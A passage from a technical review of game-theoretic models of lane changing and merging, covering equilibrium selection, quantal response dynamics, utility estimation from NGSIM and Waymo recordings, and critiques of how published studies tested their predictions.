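- they do so in 95% and 99%, which is close to merge/yield.

The order of calculation now determines the prediction. Starting again from equal probabilities with λ = 1, the program ends near wait/hold if it updates the lane changer first and then the lag driver. If it updates the lag driver first, it ends near merge/yield. If it updates both at once, as in the rounds above, it never settles and ends up alternating between values close to merge/hold and values close to wait/yield. *Stability of Mixed-Strategy-Based Iterative Logit Quantal Response Dynamics in Game Theory*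 (2013) studies this kind of iteration and finds that it can lose stability in other games too. A modeller who stops the program after a fixed number of rounds may therefore report a result that is not an equilibrium.

A more principled approach is to start at λ = 0, where both drivers choose at random, and follow the solution as λ rises in small steps. According to *Equilibrium notions and framing effects* (2010), a single branch of solutions leads from that point to one Nash equilibrium, so following it can serve as a selection rule. In the merging table, the branch leads to merge/yield. However, *Bifurcation Mechanism Design* (2017) shows that in some two-by-two games the branch may break if one player's error level stays fixed while the other's changes.

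### Rules for choosing an equilibrium

When the game has two Nash equilibria, modellers need a reason to expect one rather than the other. Some criteria for choosing come from game theory and others from traffic. *Risk-Dominant Equilibrium in Quantum Prisoner's Dilemma* (2024) describes two criteria by Harsanyi and Selten. Payoff dominance selects an equilibrium that is better for both players, so it cannot choose between the equilibria in the merge, where each driver prefers a different one. For each equilibrium, risk dominance multiplies the losses that each player would suffer by departing from it alone, then selects the equilibrium with the larger product. The losses are 3 and 5 for merge/yield and 5 and 2 for wait/hold, giving products of 15 and 10, so risk dominance selects merge/yield.

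| Rule | Equilibrium it selects |
|---|---|
| **Main-lane traffic has right of way** | Wait/hold |
| **The car in front goes first** | Merge/yield |
| **The car that reaches the end of the ramp lane sooner goes first** | Wait/hold |
| **Highest total payoff (4 against 2)** | Merge/yield |
| **Risk dominance (15 against 10)** | Merge/yield |
| **QRE branch from λ = 0** | Merge/yield |

Right of way is the most plausible explanation of how drivers coordinate, because both know the rule and know that the other knows it. The rule makes one outcome a focal point, the economist Thomas Schelling's term for an outcome that people settle on without communicating because it stands out. The rule has less influence when lag drivers often make room despite having right of way, or when drivers in dense traffic each expect to let one car in.

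A modeller can instead build right of way into the payoffs, but to influence decisions it must raise the value of some actions more than others. Lian and colleagues give the car going straight a rule payoff of 1 and the turning car 0.5. These payoffs affect decisions only because their weight varies with the actions. With a fixed weight, they would raise the value of all of a driver's actions equally.

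Which vehicle is ahead can be ambiguous. *Driving Conflict Resolution of Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2022) treats the vehicle with the shorter time to the point of conflict as the leader. In the motorway example, the lane changer is 30 metres in front but slower. It would reach the end of the acceleration lane, 150 metres ahead of it, in 7.5 seconds, and the lag driver would get there in 7.2, so the lag driver leads. If the modeller instead puts the point of conflict 100 metres ahead of the lane changer, with the same positions and speeds, the times are 5.0 and 5.2 seconds and the lane changer leads. The predicted order reverses at 120 metres.

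Total payoff seems a natural choice for a traffic authority, but adding the two drivers' utilities requires a common unit, such as seconds or money. Multiplying all of the lag driver's payoffs by four would not change that driver's choices in any Nash equilibrium, but it would change the totals to 7 for merge/yield and 8 for wait/hold. Risk dominance does not have this problem, because rescaling one driver's payoffs multiplies both products by the same number. However, it is further from how drivers see the situation, and few would recognise it as their reason for giving way.

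### Finding out what a prediction rests on

The solver can determine which equilibrium a model uses without any stated selection rule, especially in games with continuous motion, where payoffs are not written out in a table. In *Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Heterogeneous Driver Interactions at Urban Intersections*, Khakpour, Li and colleagues (2026) let each car choose its steering and acceleration over several seconds. They note that such a game can have several equilibria with different passing orders, and that the one the solver finds depends on the parameters and the starting guess. Their starting guess has every car drive towards its destination as if the others were not there. They use the Nash equilibrium to compute how a conflict resolves and do not claim that drivers solve games.

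Khakpour and colleagues also check their solutions by searching for a better plan for each car in turn while holding the other cars' plans fixed. The searches start from the solution and from two altered versions of it. If no car can gain much by changing its plan, the solution is close to an equilibrium. This test is useful, and many models lack it, but it cannot show whether a solution with a different passing order would also be close to an equilibrium.

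To find out whether a predicted passing order depends on the solution method, the modeller has to try to obtain the other order. In a small game this means listing all the equilibria. In a larger one it means starting the solver from several guesses, including one in which the lane changer goes first and one in which the lag driver does. The equivalent test is to swap the leader in a Stackelberg model, or to replace the level-0 driver in a level-k model. If the passing order changes while the utilities stay the same, the prediction depends on the modeller's choice of method. Counting these cases across a simulation or dataset and reporting their accuracy separately is useful because a model can score well on the many easy encounters with long gaps, which have only one equilibrium, without having a good rule for the contested ones.

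Small changes to the payoffs can also change the predicted outcome, so varying only the selection rule, or only the payoffs, misses part of the uncertainty. For example, if the lane changer loses 8 instead of 5 by merging when the lag driver holds, merge/yield and wait/hold are still the equilibria, and merge/yield still has the higher total payoff. But the risk-dominance products are now 15 for merge/yield and 16 for wait/hold, so risk dominance selects wait/hold. In the QRE with λ = 0.5, the probability of merging falls from 65% to 11%.

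## Estimating the utilities from recorded driving

Traffic recordings contain positions and speeds but no payoffs. To estimate a utility, the modeller turns each recorded encounter into a pair of choices, such as "merge" and "yield", and looks for payoffs under which the model would have predicted those choices. One way is to find the single set of parameters that best fits all the drivers, by least squares or maximum likelihood. Another, called revealed preference, is to work out separately which parameters could explain each choice.

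### A search within a search

Liu and colleagues fitted their merging game of 2007 with two nested calculations. In that game, the lane changer wants to spend as little time as possible on the acceleration lane without merging dangerously, and the lag driver wants to keep a steady speed. The method, which Kang and Rakha later adapted, works as follows:

1. Choose trial values for the parameters in both drivers' payoffs.
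2. For each recorded encounter, calculate the payoffs from the cars' positions and speeds, and find a Nash equilibrium.
3. Compare the equilibrium with what the two drivers did, and add up the squared differences over all encounters.
4. Change the parameters to reduce this total, and return to step 2.

Liu and colleagues wrote step 2 as a linear complementarity problem, a standard form that existing software can solve. Each action has a probability of being chosen and a shortfall, which is how far its expected payoff is below the best action's. Neither can be negative, and in an equilibrium at least one of them must be zero for every action, because a driver never chooses an action that is worse than another.

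Estimating both drivers' utilities together matters because each driver's choice depends on the other's. Kita, Tanimoto and Fukuyama (2002) had already called their version a "joint estimation model" in *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Merging-Giveway Interaction*.

The method's weakness is that a Nash equilibrium often stays the same as the payoffs change, then switches abruptly. Suppose the modeller assumes that main-lane traffic has right of way, so that the illustrative merging game always ends in wait/hold when that is an equilibrium. The lane changer's payoff for merging against a driver who holds is −5 in that game, but −0.1 or −500 would give the same prediction. All three values fit the data equally well under least squares, so the modeller may learn almost nothing from the fit about how much the lane changer fears a collision.

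A wrong rule for choosing between equilibria can also distort the estimated payoffs. If the rule selects wait/hold but some recorded encounters ended in merge/yield, the search can match those encounters only by changing the payoffs until wait/hold is no longer an equilibrium. It could do this by making merge/hold worth more to the lane changer than waiting. The fitted payoffs would then suggest that drivers prefer a conflict to waiting, although the real drivers may only have followed a different convention about who goes first.

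*A Game-Theory-Based Approach to Modeling Lane-Changing Interactions on Highway On-Ramps* (2023) repeats another criticism, from Ali and colleagues, that the game of Liu and colleagues may have a trivial solution because it measures the lane changer's payoff in time and the lag driver's in acceleration. The difference in units cannot by itself make the solution trivial, because changing the units of one driver's payoffs does not change the Nash equilibria.

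The measure of error in step 3 also affects the result. Kang and Rakha kept the two levels but replaced the squares with one minus the probability of the observed pair of actions. Under their rule, a model that gives the observed pair a probability of 10% has an error of 0.9, and one that gives it 0.1% has an error of 0.999, which is hardly worse. Maximum likelihood uses the negative logarithm of the probability instead, so the errors are 2.3 and 6.9, and an observed pair with a probability of zero has an infinite error. A model that predicts only pure equilibria would therefore have an infinite error at the first recorded merge/hold, whereas the error of a QRE would be finite.

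### Maximum likelihood with a fixed point

The likelihood is the probability that a model gives to all the recorded choices together, and the best parameters are those that make it highest. In a QRE there is a circularity to deal with. The lane changer's expected payoffs depend on how likely the lag driver is to give way, which depends in turn on the parameters that the modeller is trying to estimate. Arbis and Dixit solve this by alternating between the two:

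1. Start with guesses for the probabilities. They used 0.4 for merging and 0.5 for giving way.
2. Treat these probabilities as known and estimate the parameters by maximum likelihood.
3. Use the estimated parameters to calculate new probabilities.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the probabilities stop changing. They ran ten rounds.

#### The encounters

The recordings cover 45 minutes in April 2005 at the Powell Street on-ramp of Interstate 80 in Emeryville, California. Arbis and Dixit counted an encounter whenever the rear of a car on the ramp passed the front of a car in the neighbouring main lane, since that is the earliest moment the ramp car could move in ahead. They found 735 encounters and removed those in which either vehicle was travelling below 10 km/h, because they wanted to model interactions at speed. This left 397.

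A lane changer counted as merging if they took the gap in front of the lag driver, immediately or later. A lag driver counted as giving way if their acceleration at the moment of passing was −0.25 m/s² or lower. Arbis and Dixit chose this limit instead of zero to allow for noise in the data.

The merges selected by these rules were unusual because the lane changer was typically overtaking a queue. Lane changers averaged 31 km/h and lag drivers 17 km/h. The danger therefore came mainly from the slow lead car, rather than from a faster car behind as in the motorway example. A lane changer who passed several cars before merging could also supply several encounters. The estimates may not apply to a ramp where the main lane is faster.

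#### Payoffs and estimates

Each cell of the payoff table gives the lane changer's payoff, then the lag driver's. *G* is the lag driver's payoff for giving way.

| | Lag driver gives way | Lag driver does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Lane changer merges** | 0, *G* | *a*₁ × (own speed)², *b*₁ × (own speed)² |
| **Lane changer does not** | *a*₀ + *a*₂ × distance left, *G* | *a*₀ + *a*₂ × distance left, 0 |

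*G* = *b*₀ + *b*₂ × distance left + *b*₃ × (lead car's speed − own speed) + *b*₄ × (lane changer's speed − own speed)

The squared speeds stand for kinetic energy, and so for how bad a crash would be. Arbis and Dixit let *a*₁ vary with the difference in speed between the lead car and the lane changer, and *b*₁ with the distance between the lead car and the lag car. With speeds in km/h and distances in metres, they obtained these estimates:

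| Parameter | Estimate |
|---|---|
| ***a*₀** | −1.53 |
| ***a*₁** | 0.00157 + 0.00010 × (lead car's speed − lane changer's speed) |
| ***a*₂** | 0.0432 |
| ***b*₀** | −4.94 |
| ***b*₁** | −0.00998 + 0.00027 × distance from lag car to lead car |
| ***b*₂** | 0.0389 |
| ***b*₃** | −0.173 |
| ***b*₄** | 0.0409 |

All of the estimates differ from zero at the 5% significance level. Arbis and Dixit interpret a higher payoff as making an action more attractive. Under that interpretation, each extra 10 metres of acceleration lane lowers the odds of a merge by about 35%. They explain this by drivers staying on the ramp to get further up the queue. For each km/h that the lead car is faster, the odds of the lag driver giving way fall by 16%, but this could also happen if lag drivers ignore the ramp and react only to the car in front.

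#### Two inconsistencies in the manuscript

In Arbis and Dixit's manuscript, the formula for the choice probabilities has a minus sign in front of the payoffs, so a higher payoff makes an action *less* likely. Payoffs are therefore costs in the formula, but Arbis and Dixit interpret them as benefits when they discuss the estimates. The manuscript also gives two different rates of giving way. The rate is 53.9% in the summary of the data, but in the test samples an average of 23 out of 119 lag drivers (19%) gave way.

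The estimates help to settle both points. If payoffs are treated as benefits, then at the average speeds and distances of the 397 encounters, the lane changer merges with a probability of 42% in equilibrium and the lag driver gives way with a probability of 16%. If payoffs are treated as costs, the probabilities are 60% and 78%. Lane changers merged in 39% of the recorded encounters, so the payoffs are almost certainly benefits, and the predicted 16% is far closer to a give-way rate of 19% than to one of 54%. The calculation is rough, because the probability in an average encounter is not quite the average probability across encounters, but the differences are too large to be explained by this approximation.

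The higher rate may come from a different cut-off. The lag drivers' accelerations had a mean of −0.13 m/s² and a standard deviation of 0.88 m/s². If they followed a normal distribution, 56% would be at or below zero and 45% at or below −0.25 m/s². This is a guess, and it does not explain the 19% rate.

The manuscript and the journal article also seem to differ on the effect of speed. In the manuscript, coordination is poor when the lane changer is slow, meaning that the lane changer is more likely to merge than the lag driver is to give way. The abstract of the Arbis and Dixit article in *Accident Analysis & Prevention* concludes that lower on-ramp speed limits and longer acceleration lanes could make conflicts less likely. Anyone reusing the estimates should take the signs and the give-way rate from the journal version.

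#### The game in an average encounter

Treating payoffs as benefits and putting the average values into the formulas gives this game:

| | Lag driver gives way | Lag driver does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Lane changer merges** | 0, −2.48 | 0.15, −2.00 |
| **Lane changer does not** | 0.43, −2.48 | 0.43, 0 |

In the average encounter, the lane changer does better not to merge and the lag driver does better not to give way, whatever the other does. Neither has to predict the other's choice, so there is very little strategic interaction between them. Their interests conflict again in some other encounters. For example, if all three cars were about 8 km/h faster, the lag driver would do better to give way to a merging car than to hold.

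The lane changer's payoffs are also odd. Merging in front of a driver who does not give way is worth slightly more than merging in front of one who does, although the kinetic energy term was supposed to represent the harm of a crash. The difference of 0.15 is small and may not mean anything. It would make sense if a fast lane changer were at little risk from a slow lag car, or if the lag driver's acceleration at one moment were a poor measure of whether they were making room. The lane changer's payoffs also leave out the length of the gap, so the kinetic energy term may include part of its effect.

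#### The test on held-out encounters

Arbis and Dixit split the encounters at random ten times, each time fitting the model to 70% and testing it on the other 30%. On average, the model predicted 44.67 merges among 119 test encounters, and 45.30 occurred. It predicted that 25.44 lag drivers would give way, and 23.00 did.

This agreement is weak evidence for the game model. A logit model with a constant term reproduces the average rate of the data it is fitted to, whatever its other variables are, and in a random split the test encounters will have nearly the same rate. Giving every lane changer a 38% chance of merging, regardless of speeds or distances, would also predict about 45 merges. Arbis and Dixit also cite the matching standard deviations of the number of merges, both 5.27, in support of the model. But they calculated both from the merging rates, so the standard deviations must agree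 if the rates do. To show that the game adds something, they would have to report how well it predicts which drivers merge.

### Revealed preference

In their 2023 paper on weighted and threshold aggregation, Sarkar and colleagues estimate parameters separately for each recorded decision, rather than one set for all drivers. They look for a safety weight or safety threshold that would have made the driver's action the best one available, and call such a value rationalisable. Their data come from drone recordings of 1,667 encounters at a signalised intersection, 2,441 at a roundabout and 288 at a pedestrian crosswalk. None of these encounters is a lane change, so the results are more informative about the method than about merging.

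In the worked example, a car waits to turn right while another approaches. The table lists the turning car's safety score, followed by its progress score.

| | Approaching car speeds up | Approaching car slows down |
|---|---|---|
| **Turn** | −0.9, 1 | 0.2, −0.5 |
| **Wait** | 0.5, 0.1 | 0.8, 0.1 |

Suppose the approaching car speeds up and the turning driver waits. With a safety weight *w* and a progress weight of 1 − *w*, waiting was the best response if

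0.5*w* + 0.1(1 − *w*) ≥ −0.9*w* + 1(1 − *w*)

which simplifies to 2.3*w* ≥ 0.9. The driver's safety weight must therefore have been at least 0.39. Had the driver turned, it must have been at most 0.39. A single choice narrows the weight down to a range and no further.

The utilities change only when the threshold passes the safety score of one of the actions, and Sarkar and colleagues use this to estimate thresholds. In the example, the scores of −0.9 and 0.5 divide the scale from −1 to 1 into three intervals, so testing one threshold in each is enough. If the threshold is below −0.9, both actions count as safe enough and the driver prefers turning because it makes more progress. If it is −0.9 or higher, the driver prefers waiting, so a driver who waits could have almost any threshold.

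#### Explaining every choice

When Sarkar and colleagues assumed that drivers play a Nash equilibrium, they found a weight for each encounter that explained the choice made. Thresholds explained 68% of the choices at the intersection, 96.9% at the roundabout and 100% at the crosswalk. When they instead assumed that drivers are purely optimistic or pessimistic, like the level-0 drivers in some level-k models, weights again explained every choice, while thresholds explained between 57% and 72%.

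The perfect score for weights is nearly guaranteed. When a driver has two actions and the modeller may choose a new weight for every decision, some weight will explain the choice unless the chosen action was worse for both safety and progress. A weight of 1 explains any choice that was better for safety, and a weight of 0 explains any that was better for progress. In the example, the only choice that no weight can explain is turning in front of a car that is slowing down, because waiting scores higher on both counts. A score of 100% therefore shows that these drivers did not choose actions that were worse on both counts, but it does not show that they add up weighted objectives. The threshold model could fail, and did for nearly a third of the choices at the intersection, so its success at the crosswalk is more informative.

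The estimated values also depend on how Sarkar and colleagues chose one number from each range. For weights, they took the value that maximises the utility of the observed action. In the example, that is 1 if the driver waits and 0 if the driver turns, even though 0.4 and 0.38 would explain the same choices. They report that the weights cluster at high and low values and infer that drivers tend to concentrate on either safety or progress. But the procedure would produce much the same pattern even if every driver had a weight close to 0.39.

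They plotted each threshold as the midpoint of its range. Waiting in the example gives a midpoint of 0.05, and a choice that any threshold could explain gives exactly 0. They report average thresholds near zero and take this as a sign of stability, but the averages may be near zero partly because each choice reveals little about the threshold.

#### Weights that change with speed

Sarkar and colleagues compared drivers at different speeds to see how stable the estimates are. Weights differed significantly in 72% of the comparisons, and thresholds in 42%. Where there was a difference, faster drivers had lower safety weights and lower thresholds.

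Drivers may give safety a lower estimated weight at higher speeds for reasons other than caring less about it. A driver who has already decided to go will be travelling faster than one who has decided to stop, so the speed may be a result of the choice. The utilities also leave out comfort, so if a fast driver continues to avoid braking hard, the model can only represent that reason as a low safety weight.

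Testing the estimates on new encounters gives better evidence. Sarkar and colleagues trained a regression tree to predict a driver's weight or threshold from the speed, the manoeuvre, the type of location and the assumed model of reasoning. A regression tree predicts a number by splitting the data into groups. They trained it on 80% of the encounters, used its output to solve the games in the other 20%, and repeated this 30 times. The predictions were more accurate than those made with equal weights on safety and progress, with every solution method they used. Weights did better at the intersection and the roundabout, and thresholds did better at the crosswalk, where drivers are more cautious.

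This shows that fixed equal weights are a poor choice, but how much the game contributes is less clear. The estimated weight is usually close to 1 for drivers who wait and close to 0 for those who go, so a tree that predicts the weight comes close to predicting the decision itself. Comparing it with a tree that predicts "wait" or "go" directly from the same variables would show how much the game adds.

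### What choices cannot reveal

Some features of a utility would stay hidden even with unlimited and perfectly accurate recordings. Let *p* be the probability that the lane changer merges, and write *u*(yield, merge) for the lag driver's payoff from yielding to a merge. The lag driver's expected gain from yielding instead of holding is

*p* [*u*(yield, merge) − *u*(hold, merge)] + (1 − *p*) [*u*(yield, wait) − *u*(hold, wait)]

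Each bracket compares two of the lag driver's actions while the lane changer's action stays the same. The formula never compares a payoff when the lane changer merges with one when the lane changer waits, so the modeller can add the same number to both payoffs in the first bracket without changing the lag driver's choices.

In the illustrative merging game, adding 3 to both of the lag driver's payoffs against a merge gives a second driver:

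| | Original lag driver | Altered lag driver |
|---|---|---|
| **Merge: yield or hold** | 1 or −4 | 4 or −1 |
| **Wait: yield or hold** | 0 or 2 | 0 or 2 |
| **Gain from yielding to a merge** | 5 | 5 |
| **Gain from yielding to a driver who waits** | −2 | −2 |
| **Favourite outcome** | Wait/hold | Merge/yield |

The original driver would prefer the lane changer to stay away, while the altered driver's favourite outcome is letting someone in. But they behave identically in every Nash equilibrium and every QRE of the simultaneous game, so a modeller cannot use recordings of such encounters to distinguish them. The modeller therefore has to assume how much lag drivers mind a merge. Arbis and Dixit, for instance, make giving way worth *G* whether or not the lane changer merges.

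The missing comparison matters when someone uses the fitted payoffs for another purpose. If the lag driver moves first in a Stackelberg game, the original driver holds, but the altered driver yields because a payoff of 4 is better than 2. Choosing the equilibrium with the highest total payoff also requires the comparison. A utility estimated from a simultaneous game is therefore not safe for either use without further evidence about what drivers want.

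#### Separating the two gains

Even the two gains in the brackets are hard to estimate separately. If lag drivers in the recordings always expected a merge with a probability of 0.4, their choices would depend only on

0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × (−2) = 0.8

Gains of 8 and −4 would also give 0.8. To tell these possibilities apart, the modeller needs a variable that changes how likely the lane changer is to merge but does not directly affect the lag driver's payoffs. The distance left on the acceleration lane might serve, since the lane changer is the one who runs out of road, but Arbis and Dixit's model includes this distance in the lag driver's payoff too. At the moment of passing, the two cars' distances to the end of the lane differ only by the length of the lane changer's car. The estimates of how the drivers respond to each other then depend heavily on the assumed form of the payoffs, such as the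 use of squared speeds.

#### Rationality and scale

The rationality parameter λ has a similar problem. Doubling λ has the same effect as doubling every payoff, so only their product can be estimated from choices alone. Modellers usually set λ to 1, either explicitly or by leaving it out of the formula. Arbis and Dixit's formula has no λ, and *A Game-Theory-Based Approach to Modeling Lane-Changing Interactions on Highway On-Ramps* introduces λ as the measure of bounded rationality but omits it from the formulas it fits.

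So if the fitted weight on remaining distance is twice as large at one ramp as at another, drivers at the first ramp may care twice as much about it, or they may make fewer errors. The ratio of two coefficients for the same driver does not have this ambiguity, because λ cancels out. In Arbis and Dixit's estimates, a speed difference of 1 km/h from the lead car affects the decision to give way about four times as much as the same difference from the lane changer.

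The estimate of λ can also mask errors in the utilities. Sarkar and colleagues point out that bounded rationality can be used to explain away any choice that a model's utilities fail to predict. A low estimate of λ may therefore mean that drivers are erratic, or that the modeller has left out something drivers care about.

### Noise in the recordings

Errors in the recordings add to these difficulties, and they affect accelerations most. NGSIM's cameras recorded where each vehicle was every tenth of a second, and researchers calculate acceleration from three successive positions:

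acceleration = (next position − 2 × present position + last position) / (time step)²

If the present position is wrong by 1 centimetre, the numerator is wrong by 0.02 metres. Dividing by 0.01 turns this into an error of 2 m/s², which is eight times the limit that Arbis and Dixit use to define giving way, so the labels would be close to meaningless without smoothing.

They therefore smoothed the data with a method by Thiemann and colleagues, which replaces each value with a weighted average of the values around it. The smoothing time was half a second for positions, one second for speeds and four seconds for accelerations. The weights fall off exponentially, so with a smoothing time of four seconds, less than a quarter of the weight is within one second of the moment in question. A lag driver who brakes at 1 m/s² for just one second, exactly as the lane changer passes, gets a smoothed acceleration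 of about −0.12 m/s² and counts as not giving way.

The average also includes time after the moment of passing, so a lag driver who starts braking two seconds later, at 2 m/s² for three seconds, gets a value of about −0.3 and counts as having given way at that moment. The model assumes that both drivers choose at the same time, but some of the recorded choices to give way may be reactions to a merge that had already begun.

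*A Game-Theory-Based Approach to Modeling Lane-Changing Interactions on Highway On-Ramps* uses the same Interstate 80 recordings with a different filter and different labels. It divides each lag driver's speed record into segments and counts a segment as decelerating if the speed falls faster than 0.05 g, or about 0.5 m/s². A lag driver who slows steadily at 0.4 m/s² is therefore classed as giving way by Arbis and Dixit but as doing nothing by this paper. Estimates from the two studies are not directly comparable.

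The paper also cites researchers who consider some errors in NGSIM too serious for any cleaning to correct, so it adds a drone survey of an on-ramp in Xi'an, China, filmed at 25 frames per second from a height of 150 metres. The survey supplied 86 cases, compared with 429 from NGSIM. The model predicted 81% of the held-out NGSIM cases correctly and 85% of the held-out drone cases, but only 26 drone cases were held out, so a single case changes that result by almost four percentage points. The paper fits separate parameters to each site because driving differs between the two countries. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of noise on the NGSIM estimates, because the road, the drivers and the recording method all differ. Refitting the model to the same recordings with several smoothing times and cut-offs would be a more direct test.

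Wrong labels add uncertainty and also make drivers look less responsive than they are. Suppose lag drivers give way 80% of the time in one situation and 20% in another, and 15% of the labels are wrong in each. The recorded rates would be 71% and 29%, and a logit model would underestimate the effect of the situation by about a third. Because only the product of λ and the payoffs can be estimated, a modeller could easily attribute the weaker effect to drivers' bounded rationality instead of camera error.

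Newer recordings can reduce the noise and cover more kinds of road. *Modeling the Lane-Change Reactions to Merging Vehicles for Highway On-Ramp Simulations* tunes its payoffs to several hours of merging recorded with roadside lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Its eight sites come from a survey of 50,000 American on-ramps and represent different road layouts, whereas Arbis and Dixit's estimates come from 45 minutes of driving at a single ramp.

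## Checking predictions against recorded driving

A model can fit the recordings it was built from and still predict other drivers' behaviour poorly. A fair test therefore relies on encounters not used to fit the model, and compares its predictions with those of simpler methods. Tests of lane-changing games often hold back some data, but many omit the comparisons that would show whether modelling lane changes as a game improves the predictions.

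### What a fair test needs

The modeller should put all of a vehicle's data in either the training set or the test set, as Abassi, Bouazzouni and colleagues (2026) do in *NOVA*. They found a correlation of 0.93 between one time step and the next in smoothed NGSIM recordings. If neighbouring moments of the same journey are in both sets, the model is tested on data very similar to the data it was trained on.

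The simplest baseline is to predict the most common outcome every time, and Kang and Rakha's 86% is given without that comparison. A more demanding baseline is a one-sided model, which can be an ordinary logit. It predicts the lane changer's choice from the same speeds and distances but gives the lag driver no payoffs and no choice.

A game may not predict merging better than a one-sided model. In the QRE of the merging table, the lane changer's probability of merging depends on *q*, the probability that the lag driver yields. In a fitted model, *q* depends in turn on the measured speeds and distances, so the probability of merging is a function of these measurements alone. A flexible logit can reproduce that function without a game. The game should predict better when something changes the lag driver's behaviour but not the measurements, such as a new priority rule. Testing a model on a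 different road from the one it was fitted to is therefore more informative than testing it on more drivers from the same road.

Scores for single encounters matter too, because totals like those that Arbis and Dixit reported do not show whether a model can tell which drivers will merge. Suppose drivers change lanes in 20 out of 100 encounters, and a model predicts 25 lane changes, of which 10 are correct. The usual scores are:

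- **Accuracy**, the share of all predictions that are correct, is 75%.
- **Precision**, the share of predicted lane changes that happened, is 40%.
- **Recall**, the share of actual lane changes that the model predicted, is 50%.
- **F1**, which combines precision and recall and is high only if both are, is 0.44.
- **Balanced accuracy**, the average of the recalls for changing and staying, is 66%.

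Always predicting "stay" is 80% accurate, which is better than the model, but it misses every lane change and its balanced accuracy is 50%. Either method can therefore look better, depending on which score is reported.

### A test on 7,636 lane changes

Chung, Talebpour and Hamdar (2025), in *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic*, tested a quantal response equilibrium (QRE) on the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a public collection of 20-second clips recorded by Waymo's self-driving cars in several American cities. They extracted 7,636 lane changes in which the sensors detected both a lead and a lag vehicle. A Waymo car was the lane changer in 533 of these and the lag vehicle in 1,706. In the rest, humans drove both the lane-changing vehicle and the lag vehicle.

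All of these lane changers did change lanes, so the choice in the game is between cooperating and "defecting", the usual term in game theory for not cooperating. Chung and colleagues assigned these labels with k-means clustering, which sorts data into a chosen number of groups of similar observations. They used ten measurements for lane changers and four for lag vehicles. Cooperative lane changers took 4.6 seconds on average, compared with 3.6 for the others, and crossed the line at a shallower angle. Cooperative lag vehicles slowed by 5.0 metres per second, while the others sped up by 1.5.

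By these labels, Waymo cars cooperated more often than human drivers, both as lane changers (69% of cases against 58%) and as lag vehicles (33% against 26%). But a lag vehicle that brakes for a red light or a queue also loses speed, and the clustering may count this as cooperation. A statistical test confirmed that the cooperative and non-cooperative groups differ in the measurements, which was expected because the clustering used those same measurements to separate them.

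#### The model and its predictions

The model predicts both labels from 11 variables measured before the lane change, such as the gaps and relative speeds. Each role has a utility for each of the four outcomes. The utility is fixed at zero when both vehicles defect, and each of the other three utilities has 12 coefficients. The model uses separate sets of coefficients for human drivers facing other humans, human drivers facing Waymo cars, and Waymo cars facing humans, so it has 216 utility parameters in total, plus six rationality parameters.

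Chung and colleagues fitted the model to 70% of the lane changes and tested it on the other 30%, repeating this with ten random splits. In an average test set of 2,291 lane changes, the model predicted 1,341.88 cooperative lane changers and 632.88 cooperative lag vehicles, and the actual numbers were 1,347.40 and 630.60. Assuming that every vehicle cooperated at the average rate for its role in the training data would have given about 1,344 and 635, so these totals are no evidence that the model can distinguish between drivers.

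The scores for single outcomes are more useful:

| | Share of lane changes | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperate** | 19% | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| **Only the lane changer cooperates** | 40% | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| **Only the lag vehicle cooperates** | 9% | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| **Both defect** | 32% | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.45 |

The average of the four F1 scores, called the macro F1, is 0.48. The model's overall accuracy, calculated from the recalls and the shares, is about 53%, compared with 40% for always guessing the most common outcome. The model therefore makes about 22% fewer errors than this baseline, which would have a macro F1 of 0.14. Chung and colleagues call the predictive ability moderate and point out that cooperative and defective driving are harder to tell apart than changing lanes and staying.

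The standard deviations they report suggest that the improvement comes mainly from telling lag vehicles apart. For the number of cooperative lag vehicles, the standard deviation is 16.14 in the model and 21.37 in the observed data. They treat the difference as a slight underestimate, but the observed figure is what results from giving every lag vehicle the same chance of cooperating. A model that can tell vehicles apart makes more confident predictions, which lowers the standard deviation. For lane changers the figures are 22.40 and 23.56, so the model separates them far less well.

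Part of the model's success with lag vehicles may come from how they are labelled. The label depends partly on the vehicle's change in speed, which is calculated from its initial speed, and that initial speed is also one of the model's inputs. An unusually fast vehicle is likely to slow down whether or not anyone moves in front of it, and the model can learn this pattern without learning anything about cooperation.

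#### The missing one-sided model

Chung and colleagues compare their model with a null model that has only a constant for each outcome. On the full dataset, the null model's log-likelihood is −10,542 and the complete model's is −7,521, where a value closer to zero is better. But the null model barely improves on tossing a coin for each vehicle, which gives −10,586. Using the overall rate of cooperation for each role gives about −9,680. A model with only constants can reproduce those rates, so the search for the null model's best fit probably did not finish. Measured from −9,680, the complete model's improvement is still large, but more than a quarter smaller.

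A more revealing comparison would use two separate logits, one for each role, with the same 11 variables. They would need only 72 coefficients to cover the same types of encounter. If they predicted as well as the QRE, assuming that each driver anticipates the other would not have improved the predictions.

The counts give weak evidence of interaction. Lag vehicles cooperated in 32% of encounters with a cooperative lane changer and in 21% of those with a defecting one. Their drivers may have been reacting to how the lane changer drove, but traffic conditions could also have affected both vehicles. Comparing encounters with similar speeds and gaps would help to separate the two explanations.

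#### Rationality and social dilemmas

Chung and colleagues fit a rationality parameter λ that averages 2.13 for lag vehicles and 1.53 for lane changers, and is mostly higher for Waymo cars than for human drivers. They conclude that lag vehicles and Waymo cars behave more predictably. However, recorded choices alone cannot separate λ from the size of the payoffs, so something else must have determined these values.

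The estimation included a penalty to keep the utility coefficients small, but the penalty did not apply to the rationality parameter λ. The best solution would therefore be to shrink the coefficients and raise λ to its upper limit of 10. All six published values of λ are between 1.2 and 2.4, so the search seems to have stopped before reaching that solution, and the differences between the values are poor evidence about how rational the drivers were.

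The study's best-known question is whether lane changes are social dilemmas, in which both vehicles would do well to cooperate but at least one has a reason not to. There are three types:

- In a **prisoner's dilemma**, a player does better by defecting whatever the other does.
- In a **stag hunt**, a player does better by cooperating if the other cooperates, and by defecting if the other defects.
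- In a **chicken game**, a player does better by defecting if the other cooperates, and by cooperating if the other defects.

Chung and colleagues found a dilemma for the lane changer in about 4% of cases and for the lag vehicle in about 11%. Most of these dilemmas were stag hunts or prisoner's dilemmas. Only 4 lane changers and 54 lag vehicles were in a chicken game. Both vehicles faced a dilemma of some type in 33 of the 7,636 lane changes.

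These counts depend on comparisons that choices cannot reveal. For a dilemma, a player must prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, and the other player's action differs between those two outcomes. The problem is visible in the lane changer's payoffs from one event that the paper prints in full:

| | Lag vehicle cooperates | Lag vehicle defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Lane changer cooperates** | −0.030 | −0.140 |
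| **Lane changer defects** | −0.433 | 0 |

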